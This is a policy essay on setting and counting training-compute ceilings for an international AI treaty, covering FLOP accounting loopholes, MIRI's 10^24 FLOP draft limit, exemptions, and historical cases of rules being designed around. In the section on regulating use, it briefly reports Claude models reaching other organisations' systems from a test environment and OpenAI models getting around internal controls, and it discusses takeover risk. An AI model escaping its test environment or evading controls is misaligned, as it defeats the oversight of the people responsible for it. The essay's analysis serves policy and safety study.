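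Both limits apply to a training run, but the draft's definitions leave unclear whether successive runs on the same model add up. Ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would total almost 10^24. Inspectors from the United States and China must approve each run above 10^22 in advance, so they could block this. But runs below 10^22 need no approval, and a hundred of those could also approach 10^24. Drafters could close the gap by counting all the training a model has received since the treaty took effect.

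Pistillo and Villalobos would even count some inference. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute on each request can replace a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute. They would therefore treat a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 1,000 times the normal compute per request as a 10^26 FLOP model. That may be a fair estimate of what the model can do, but it doesn't suit a limit on training, because customers may decide how much compute to use per request long after training ends. A separate rule for running models would make more sense.

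### Building on an existing model

Many developers start from someone else's weights. A rule that counted only each developer's own compute would let a chain of companies build a very large model through steps that were each legal. The European Commission therefore requires developers who merge models, or start from existing weights, to count the compute that went into those weights.

It is more lenient with outside companies that modify a finished model than with the original developer, whose later work all counts. An outside company normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose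 models.

The Commission chose a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number would cover small changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. The Commission also wants to spare the many firms that make minor adjustments, and it expects few current modifications to reach a third.

A third is a large allowance for a rule meant to act as a ceiling. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is over the threshold, but neither company would normally have to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk. If eight companies in a row each added just under a third to the version they received, the total would rise almost tenfold. A treaty that borrowed this rule would at least have to measure every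 addition against the first version.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, had a different gap. It would have covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations only if the starting model had already passed 10^26. As Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill, a developer could have started with a model below that threshold and added a great deal of fine-tuning without any of it counting.

They also point to model expansion, in which a developer adds new, untrained weights to a trained model and continues training. In the experiments they cite, this saved 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train a model of the larger size from scratch. They suggest lowering the threshold for expanded models to account for this saving, by half or even by four fifths. With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the four-fifths reduction would limit these models to 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

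Casper and colleagues would leave out the compute behind anything free for everyone to use. The records for open models are often poor, and anyone can already reach that level of capability without effort. They would still count the compute behind models that the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months, because a company could otherwise publish a half-trained model and then continue training it with the count reset to zero.

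This exemption suits a reporting law, which is meant to find the developers doing the most training, but it would defeat a ceiling on compute. A developer could download an open model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, train it further with the same amount, and end up with a model trained with nearly twice the permitted compute.

### Data and lessons from other models

Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. If the developer keeps only the best tenth, collecting a trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so generating the data alone takes twice the compute that the proposed ceiling allows.

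The European Commission counts the compute used to generate machine-written training text, including text that is later discarded, unless the data are publicly accessible. It makes this exception because people may be unable to tell public machine-written text from other public text. A company could publish its data to keep the compute out of the count, although its competitors could then use the data too. It is also unclear how to divide the compute when a developer uses one collection of text to train five models.

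Distillation is a bigger loophole, because a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher) and picks up much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training. They point out that DeepSeek-V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, from which it partly learned. The European Commission also counted teachers in its draft but excluded them in the final version.

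Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators either apply the rules to every student whose teacher was above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for all students. The first option would catch a company that trains a huge teacher in secret and sells only the student. The second would also catch students of smaller teachers, but a factor of ten is the high end of what distillation saves. In one comparison they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, which is a factor of 2.5. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure these savings.

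A ceiling removes part of the problem, because training a new teacher above 10^24 FLOP would itself be illegal. But existing models would make excellent teachers. Scher and colleagues count only computation that adjusts a model's weights, so they don't appear to count the teacher's training or the text it generates. They rely on inspectors instead. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over all the training code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors could reject training on a teacher's outputs if they recognised it.

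A developer that buys data or answers from another company may not know how much compute went into them. Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates and add a separate threshold on project cost, since the developer knows what it paid. A cost threshold would also cover data written by people, which can be very expensive but takes no compute.

### Which operations count

Many models consist of specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Suppose a model has 400 billion weights, uses 20 billion of them for each token, and trains on 8 trillion tokens. Counting only the weights used for each token gives 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, while counting all the weights gives 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

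The European Commission offers the formula based on total weights only for certain dense models, which use every weight for every token. For other models, developers multiply the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, which gives a lower figure than the formula would. This method is also the better choice for a treaty because it counts the operations the chips perform, although it lets developers build models with many more weights under the same limit.

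Chips also do some work that the formula leaves out. To save memory, they may repeat calculations instead of storing the results. Repeating the whole prediction step raises the work by a third, from six operations per weight per token to eight. The European Commission lets developers leave repeated work out of their count. Casper and colleagues would count everything the hardware does, even multiplications by zero. Their rule seems easier to check, since an inspector with chip records wouldn't have to subtract the repeated work.

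Drafters also have to decide how to count operations in different number formats. An H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but less precisely. If a treaty counted two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation, developers could do 2 × 10^24 8-bit operations under a 10^24 ceiling. The European Commission counts all operations equally. Scher and colleagues use either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an operation on numbers shorter than 16 bits still counts as one, and an operation on longer numbers counts as more than one.

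Inspectors who count operations from the hardware need the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training, or they could miss half the operations in an 8-bit run. A treaty should also mention integers, as Biden's order did with the phrase "integer or floating-point operations". Otherwise a developer might train with integers and claim to have used no FLOP.

### Failed runs, experiments and safety work

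Before the final run, developers try out designs, abandon some versions and repeat others. The European Commission does not count work that improves a model only through what people learned from it, such as exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. It also does not count tests of finished models or the training of auxiliary models, including those that score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

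Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on developing the final system, because companies could otherwise relabel important work as research. They accept that general research will remain a grey area, and want developers to file an itemised report explaining each estimate and exemption.

Their approach is probably better as a trigger, since it finds the big projects. As a ceiling, it would limit total research instead of individual training runs. A laboratory could break the law with a thousand small, harmless experiments, and lawyers would argue about when one project ended and the next began. The Commission's approach would let a developer train ten versions with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and keep the best, but each version would stay under the ceiling. Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run falls between the two, since it includes large searches for the best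 training settings.

Counting safety work toward a training limit gives companies near the limit a reason to do less of it. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. The European Commission exempts safety tests but counts anything that directly changes the weights, which would include refusal training. The Commission's rule is safer for a limit because much post-training makes models both better behaved and more useful. If safety training were exempt, a company could describe a large reinforcement learning run as safety work, and inspectors would have trouble proving otherwise.

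### Several organisations, one model

If each organisation had its own allowance, three partners could each contribute 9 × 10^23 FLOP to the same model. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as a single developer, which would also stop the partners from publishing half-trained versions for each other to continue training. Partners without a formal agreement could still try this.

The European Commission decides case by case who is responsible for a consortium's model, and therefore who files the paperwork. It is usually the coordinator, but sometimes the consortium itself. A ceiling would be simpler to apply if the running total of training compute stayed with the model. Each organisation would pass on the total with the weights, and the next one would add its own training. If a model arrived without a reliable total, the safest default would be to assume that it had already reached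 the limit.

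## Setting the limit and deciding what to exempt

After drafters agree on how to count operations, they must choose a limit. Published proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold spread, and none is based on a measurement of how much compute a catastrophic system would take. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is the most useful to study because it explains its numbers and identifies which ones are guesses.

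### The draft agreement's thresholds

The draft caps training at 10^24 FLOP and post-training at 10^23 FLOP. Only runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. During an approved run, the technical body that administers the agreement could ask for copies of the unfinished model, and could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not test for that ability, so the authors presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A company that exceeded them to train a translation model could not use that purpose as a defence.

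Arms-control treaties often set numerical limits to avoid disputes over definitions. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what the navies already had, so the signatories had to scrap dozens of large warships.

MIRI's ceiling is also lower than the compute used to train some existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. They had published the weights of many of these, and no government could recall them, so the draft lets people keep using older models.

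### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk, but doesn't know how much compute that allows. When it chose its limit, AI companies were already saying they couldn't rule out their models helping novices make biological weapons, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI concluded that frontier models might be close to some dangerous abilities, so it set the limit below the frontier.

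A ceiling that is too low also deprives the world of some useful products until governments raise it, while one that is too high could allow someone to train an AI that kills everyone. This is a strong argument for starting low, but it assumes that governments would raise the ceiling once the evidence justified it. Under the draft, the United States and China would each have a veto over permanent changes, so either could keep the ceiling too low for decades.

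Better training methods also make the 10^24 FLOP limit less strict. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one or two years after publication, and cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP on the starting date would therefore match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2025. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so developers could probably still train a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 legally when the ban began.

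MIRI is betting that nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods known when the agreement starts. Inspectors would not look at runs as small as 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI is also betting that nobody can build it with that much compute and methods discovered in secret afterwards.

The rule about older models involves a third bet. The draft would permit any model that existed on the starting date, so MIRI's 2025 judgement that frontier models weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense would still have to be true on that date. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also need more invasive controls on inference.

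### What sixteen chips can do

A ceiling is worth little if people can exceed it on chips that nobody is watching. The draft would therefore move every cluster with more than the computing power of 16 H100s into a declared and monitored facility. Smaller clusters could stay where they are. Suppose each of 16 chips does 10^15 useful operations per second:

16 × 10^15 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

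10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 723 days

MIRI gets 730 days by assuming that the chips train with 8-bit numbers, run at half their peak speed and never stop. An H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers is slightly under 2 × 10^15 operations per second. With 16-bit numbers and the same utilisation, the chips would run at half the speed and take four years.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 16 H100s at 10^15 operations per second each | At half that speed |
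|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (approval needed above this) | 7 days | 15 days |
| 10^23 (ceiling for post-training) | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10^24 (ceiling for training) | 2 years | 4 years |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 1,000 years | 2,000 years |

Two years is a long time to keep an illegal run secret, and better methods might make the model obsolete before it was finished. But the post-training row looks like a weakness in the draft. A group with 16 unmonitored chips could take an old model and exceed the post-training ceiling in about ten weeks. The chips' memory would be too small to fully retrain the largest models, though techniques that adjust only some of the weights need less. Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit may have to drop to eight chips, but that would only double the time, to about five months.

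The limits also have to be high enough not to affect ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the agreement puts one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. A home computer would therefore have to train a model non-stop for one to three years before its owner needed approval.

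Businesses and universities would notice the rules much more. The definition of a covered cluster includes every supercomputer, even one that only forecasts the weather. The ceiling wouldn't apply to physics-based forecasts, because they don't adjust an AI model's weights, but inspectors would still want to check what the machine was doing. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and should be refined to clearly exclude things like spellcheckers.

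### Other proposed limits

An earlier draft treaty, from 2023, has the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP but would start regulation at 10^21. The campaign group PauseAI wants to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. It counts a model as more powerful if it has over 10^12 weights, takes over 10^25 FLOP to train, or is likely to be more capable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a model could count as more powerful with just over half of GPT-4's compute.

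Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 operations, more than any model had used when he proposed it. He would also forbid running a model at more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do.

| Proposal | Forbidden above | Other duties above |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty of 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 |
| MIRI | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 |
| PauseAI | 10^25, among other tests | |
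| Aguirre | 10^27, and 10^20 per second | 10^25, or 10^18 per second |
| EU's AI Act | No ceiling | 10^25 |
| California and New York | No ceiling | 10^26 |

The figures don't all measure the same thing. Keep the Future Human, the essay in which Aguirre proposes his caps, counts all the computation that led to an answer, including training the model, preparing its data and running it. If another model wrote some of the data, that model's compute counts too. A project that totals 10^27 FLOP by this method might total much less by MIRI's. The difference could easily be tenfold for a developer that relies heavily on machine-written data, but is unlikely to be a thousandfold.

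The proposals also have different aims. Aguirre wants his cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and says the cap probably won't stop AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless it is set quite low. He would handle that danger with strict legal liability and licensing, so the cap is only a backstop. MIRI has no confidence that regulators could recognise a safe design, so it relies more on its ceiling. Someone mainly worried about unemployment might want an even lower ceiling than MIRI's, because small improvements in AI could still put people out of work.

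The compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold a year, so a 10^24 FLOP run in late 2025 could produce a model that would have taken about 9 × 10^24 FLOP two years earlier. MIRI's ceiling is therefore considerably more permissive than the same limit would have been in 2023.

### How guesses become a limit

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. An invented example shows how sensitive the limit is to both.

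Suppose negotiators ask experts how large a training run would have to be to produce a catastrophic system with current methods. On average, the experts see a 1 percent chance that the danger begins between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, 4 percent between 10^24 and 10^25, 10 percent between 10^25 and 10^26, and 20 percent between 10^26 and 10^27. Suppose also that somebody will always train right up to the limit, and that each tenfold increase in the limit brings one unit of benefit, such as new medicines and products.

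The negotiators should raise the ceiling as long as the added chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe, is less than one unit.

| Raising the ceiling | Added chance of catastrophe | Worthwhile if a catastrophe costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| From 10^23 to 10^24 | 1% | 100 units |
| From 10^24 to 10^25 | 4% | 25 units |
| From 10^25 to 10^26 | 10% | 10 units |
| From 10^26 to 10^27 | 20% | 5 units |

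If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 30 units, the negotiators should set the limit at 10^24, because raising it to 10^25 would add an expected loss of 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 units for a gain of one. If the loss would be 8 units, they should raise the limit to 10^26. If the loss would be 30 units but they think the experts' probability estimates are all ten times too high, they should raise it to at least 10^27. Fairly ordinary disagreements about the inputs can therefore lead to limits across the whole range of real proposals.

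The loss from human extinction would presumably be far greater than 30 units. At 1,000 units, even 10^24 is too high in this example, and as the loss grows, the best ceiling falls towards zero. The best ceiling then depends on the chance that a very small run is dangerous, which is the chance experts are least able to estimate. It isn't obviously zero. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that the learning a person does in a lifetime takes about 10^24 FLOP, the same as MIRI's ceiling. Nobody knows how to train a model that efficiently, but the human brain suggests that it is physically possible.

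So a calculation like this can't justify MIRI's number on its own. MIRI goes no lower than 10^24 partly because models of that size have seemed harmless so far, and partly because much lower limits would be hard to enforce and would start to affect ordinary users. These are sensible judgements about practicality and past experience.

The right limit also depends on when the treaty takes effect. Two years of progress at threefold a year would lower the experts' guesses by a factor of nine, almost a full row of the table. Negotiators who would choose 10^26 today should therefore choose 10^25 for a treaty that takes effect in two years.

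Governments must also decide how much risk to accept. Lifland and colleagues give an example in which American regulators allow each of three companies about a 1 percent chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. They point out that this is enormously high by aviation standards. The regulators in the example accept it because they assume the United States is racing China and that an unregulated race would carry a 75 percent risk. An international agreement could aim for a much lower risk because neither country would have to worry as much about falling behind.

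### What a low limit would cost

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* replied that a government moratorium would delay benefits in drug development, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and education, as well as uses nobody had thought of yet. Those objections apply even more to MIRI's agreement, which might last for decades.

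Supporters of a ceiling answer that most of the benefits don't need enormous general models. According to Aguirre, the protein-structure program AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. That would be around 2 × 10^20 FLOP, so a laboratory could train it under MIRI's draft without needing permission. Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models no larger than GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of growth as people found new uses for them. But Webb was imagining that developers would keep improving models of that size, and they could do much less of that under MIRI's agreement, which would also restrict research into better methods.

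General models have become more useful to science since then, which strengthens the critics' case. People could still use the models that existed when the ban began, but they would lose the next few generations. Aguirre accepts that slower progress against disease is "a real cost" but argues that humanity can collect the benefits later, once it knows how to build such systems safely. That is true for humanity as a whole, but not for patients who die before a treatment is available.

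The economic cost would fall partly on people who have invested in chips and data centres for training larger models. The draft wouldn't take their property, and they could still earn money by running older models. In the United States, the government would have to pay compensation for any chips it seized. But many investors have paid for growth that the agreement would prevent. Scher and colleagues list costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their plan, along with the loss of America's technological lead.

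A ceiling would also protect companies that already have large models. A 10^24 run costs around a million dollars, so a start-up could afford the largest legal training run. But it would have to compete against existing models trained with hundreds of times as much compute, and it could never legally catch up. A reporting law with a high threshold does much less damage to competition.

### State power over computing

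Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, was one of the first to argue that such rules could be more dangerous than the technology. Howard (2023) warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that if AI became extremely powerful, the few people with full access to the best models could dominate everyone else, and that licensing would make this worse by letting a small board decide who got access. He also pointed out that gamers' graphics chips can train models, and concluded that governments could enforce a limit only by watching everyone's computers.

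The 16-chip allowance is a partial answer, because it leaves gamers alone for now. But the draft would give governments 120 days to find every larger cluster and start monitoring it, and officials would also track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers. They argue that the present course is riskier, because perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence that obeyed its owners. They suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards.

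Their comparison depends on superintelligence being a realistic prospect. Someone who thinks it is decades away would see a new surveillance system and no benefit to offset it. But a numerical limit on compute has one advantage for people who distrust the state. Lifland and colleagues note that it applies equally to every frontier company, while an official who judges each company's safety could punish one the government dislikes.

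American law may also be an obstacle. Brookings found no federal or state agency with clear authority to order a moratorium, and thought companies had a good but untested argument that the First Amendment protects training on lawfully obtained data. Friedman made a related objection to the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026). He argued that even an alarmed president would have to deal with private owners, Congress, the courts and the need for Senate consent to treaties.

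Congress could supply some of the missing authority. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their September 2026 bill, proposes a new federal agency and prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until the agency had working rules, but the summary gives no compute figure for what counts as advanced. Developers facing such severe penalties would need a clear limit, which is easiest to write as a number.

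### Regulating use instead of development

Howard's alternative was to regulate what people do with AI. He argued that a model is only a mathematical function and can't harm anyone until somebody uses it, just as a computer is harmless until someone sends a blackmail threat with it. Governments could hold people liable for harmful uses, set strict rules for areas such as medicine, and make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. They could also protect the infrastructure, for example by making DNA printers refuse to produce dangerous sequences. Open models would let far more people work on defences.

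This would avoid most of the drawbacks of a ceiling, and it makes sense for the many harms that happen only when a person misuses a model. A bank that denies loans unfairly is breaking the law whether its model took 10^20 or 10^26 FLOP to train. The approach works less well against people whom the threat of punishment doesn't deter, such as terrorists. Scher and colleagues add that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be much cheaper than the defences against them, and that attackers may have the advantage for a while even where defenders eventually win.

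Howard's distinction between development and use is hard to maintain when the risk is loss of control. Developers run their models during training, test them and give them work inside the company long before any customer sees them. The Claude models that reached other organisations' systems from a test environment were still being tested. OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) mentions a security breach inside OpenAI in which models got around controls, though it records no harm. A law on use could cover internal testing, but a regulator would then be supervising development.

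Newer critics are less convinced that regulating use is a light burden on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argue that it can also seriously burden development, because compliance costs discourage customers from adopting AI. They also think rules about individual models have the wrong target, since a growing share of a system's abilities comes from the software around a model and the compute used to run it. This is partly why they prefer to regulate large developers as companies, though their approach would still let a careful company build a superintelligence.

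Other proposals for an international treaty would use a compute threshold to trigger oversight instead of a ban. *new ai safety treaty paper out*, which announces a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, recommends rigorous oversight above a set amount of compute, with audits of models and information security. This would stop fewer harmless projects than a ban, but auditors would have to recognise dangerous models to know when to refuse permission, which is the problem a compute limit was meant to avoid.

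### What to exempt

The draft agreement allows exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that the head of the technical body considers safe. Exempt projects could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could expect routine approval. An earlier version, Article IV in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, required a two-thirds vote of the executive council for an exemption. The November 2025 draft lets the technical body grant one unless a council member vetoes it. The new process is quicker, but it gives one official a lot of influence over which companies may train large models. This makes the limit less neutral, and neutrality is what makes a numerical rule attractive.

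Medicine is probably the most popular exemption and one of the hardest to define safely. A model that designs proteins for new drugs may also be able to design toxins. President Biden's executive order treated biological models more strictly than others, and Aguirre thinks an expert virology model should face extra scrutiny even if it can do nothing else. A better exemption would cover particular medical tasks, such as reading scans, and exclude models that design biological molecules. PauseAI gives image recognition for diagnosing cancer as an example of a narrow system it doesn't want to stop.

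Self-driving cars seem safer to exempt because the model has a narrow job, although driving well in unusual situations takes a good deal of general knowledge. A company might argue that its cars need a large language model to understand road signs and passengers. Inspectors could limit the exemption to models trained mainly on driving data, but they would also have to make sure that nobody retrained an exempt model for something else.

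Most safety tests don't need an exemption, because they only run the model, which doesn't change its weights and so isn't a training run. A test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss would need one, because researchers deliberately retrain the model to be dangerous. Such a test is valuable, but it produces the kind of model the agreement is supposed to prevent. Lifland and colleagues would like exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring under their proposed limit on using new models for AI research. They would drop the exemptions if these made the rule too complicated or too easy to cheat.

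Legislators can also exempt small developers. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill, introduced on December 8, that would cap the share of compute a developer spends on frontier AI research. It would apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Because a developer must meet both conditions, the bill would exempt a university that trains one large model and a rich company that trains only small ones. This exemption suits a rule meant to slow the leading companies, but it would be a serious loophole in a ceiling on training compute, since even a small company could afford to build the forbidden system.

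ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would put all frontier development in a single international institution, which amounts to exempting one laboratory. One objection is that if nobody knows how to control a system above the ceiling, an international laboratory doesn't either. If systems above the ceiling are safe, every government will want its own exemption. An international laboratory would have the advantage of facing no competitors, so it could stop for a year after a worrying test result without losing its lead, provided its member governments let it.

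## How a limit loses its effect, and what can be done

Even if a limit of 10^24 FLOP stayed in place for decades, the models trained under it could become more dangerous every year, for two reasons. First, people design their projects around whatever number the rule contains, though drafters can prevent much of this by choosing the measure well. Second, researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, which would happen even if every developer obeyed the rule.

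### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, noticed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials rely on it to control something. He was writing about monetary policy. The amount of money in Britain had moved fairly predictably with incomes and interest rates, but the pattern weakened when the authorities tried to steer the economy by it, because banks and their customers changed their behaviour. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is a number that people aim for, as opposed to the harm that legislators want to prevent.)

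Compute and capability have risen together in a period when developers used about as much compute as they could afford. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the most ambitious developers would all train with just under that amount. Almost none of the differences between their models would then come from compute, and every improvement would come from something the limit doesn't cover.

### Warships built to the limit

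The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped each country's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. For cruisers, which are smaller and faster warships, it limited only the individual ship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Few cruisers were that large. The American Omaha class, then under construction, displaced about 7,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. Britain wanted the higher limits because it meant to keep a few ships of nearly 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns.

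Within a few years of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, all five signatories were building the largest cruisers it allowed, at 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. A navy that built anything smaller risked meeting a stronger ship. The treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed by building more of them instead of battleships. A limit on the size of single training runs has the same gap, because a developer may carry out as many runs of the maximum size as it can pay for.

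The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped total cruiser tonnage, with one allowance for ships with guns over 6.1 inches and another for the rest. Japan had used up its allowance for the larger guns, so it designed the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns on mountings it could replace later. Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936 and from 1939 refitted the ships with ten 8-inch guns. A developer could do something similar by training a model to just below the compute limit, passing inspection, and continuing the training after its government left the treaty. Drafters should therefore ask how quickly someone could turn a legal system into an illegal one, as well as whether it is legal when inspected.

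The 1930 treaty also exempted ships of up to 600 tons. Japan crammed much of a destroyer's armament onto torpedo boats just under that weight. One of them, the Tomozuru, was so top-heavy that it capsized in a storm in 1934, killing about 100 of its crew. Designers trying to stay under a limit may give up safety margins that the limit doesn't measure.

### Chips built to the limit

On October 7, 2022 the US government began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992.

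By early November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its data transfer cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023. Its processing score was more than three times the threshold, but it was legal to export because its data transfer was too slow to meet the restriction's other condition.

| Chip | Processing score | Data transfer (GB/s) | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
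|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free to export | Licence needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free to export | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet made | Free to export |

Slower data transfer makes it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, but good engineers can work around much of the problem. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

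In October 2023 the government rewrote the thresholds and dropped the data-transfer condition, so any chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. To stop buyers from combining many small chips, it also covered chips that scored at least 1,600 if they had 5.92 or more points per square millimetre. For many chips that scored between 2,400 and 4,800, exporters only had to notify the government. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368. The H20 was much slower than an H100 at training but had more and faster memory, which made it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, and in July it said it would grant licences.

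The 2022 rule covered only products that met both of its conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by failing whichever condition required the smaller sacrifice. A rule that applies when a product meets either condition is much harder to design around. The California bill that would cap research compute also applies only when both its compute and spending thresholds are met.

The rewrite also took a year. That delay is a nuisance in export control, but under a limit on training runs, a developer could use the year to train a model that nobody can take back.

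Training compute is harder to manipulate than data-transfer speed or perplexity. But a limit on compute still gives developers a reason to get more from each training operation, through better methods, more use of other models' outputs, or more inference.

### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. MIRI's figure of threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023, with the size of each, the amount of text it trained on, and its loss on standard collections of Wikipedia articles and news text. They then fitted a scaling law with time added:

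L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since a starting date. A, B, α and β are constants. The terms with a and b make each weight and token count for a little more every year. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the formula and tested them on models they had left out of the fitting. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

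They also estimated the effect of the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. They added a term that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same proportion, and the best fit was 4.6 percent. An older design would need about 7.2 times as much compute to make up that difference (confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), which is equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

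The estimate has well-known weaknesses. Projected over 2014 to 2023, it implies that methods improved 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues never saw a gain that large between any two models in their data. Developers adopted better methods and bigger runs at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of them lowered the loss. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) adds that developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If developers with better methods also use more compute, the formula underestimates progress because it attributes some of the methods' gains to compute. It overestimates progress if groups with small budgets have the best methods. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho accepts that the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his estimate.

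### The newer estimates

Most estimates since then are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a combined capability score from 38 tests instead of loss. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, it looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with the same recipe. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised the score by 0.168. Better methods raised frontier scores by 0.297 a year at fixed compute, which is equivalent to 0.297 / 0.168 ≈ 1.77 such multiplications, or about six times more compute each year (e^1.77 ≈ 6). However, the 0.168 figure came from only twelve models. Two of the families imply a rate of four- or fivefold a year, while the third implies twentyfold.

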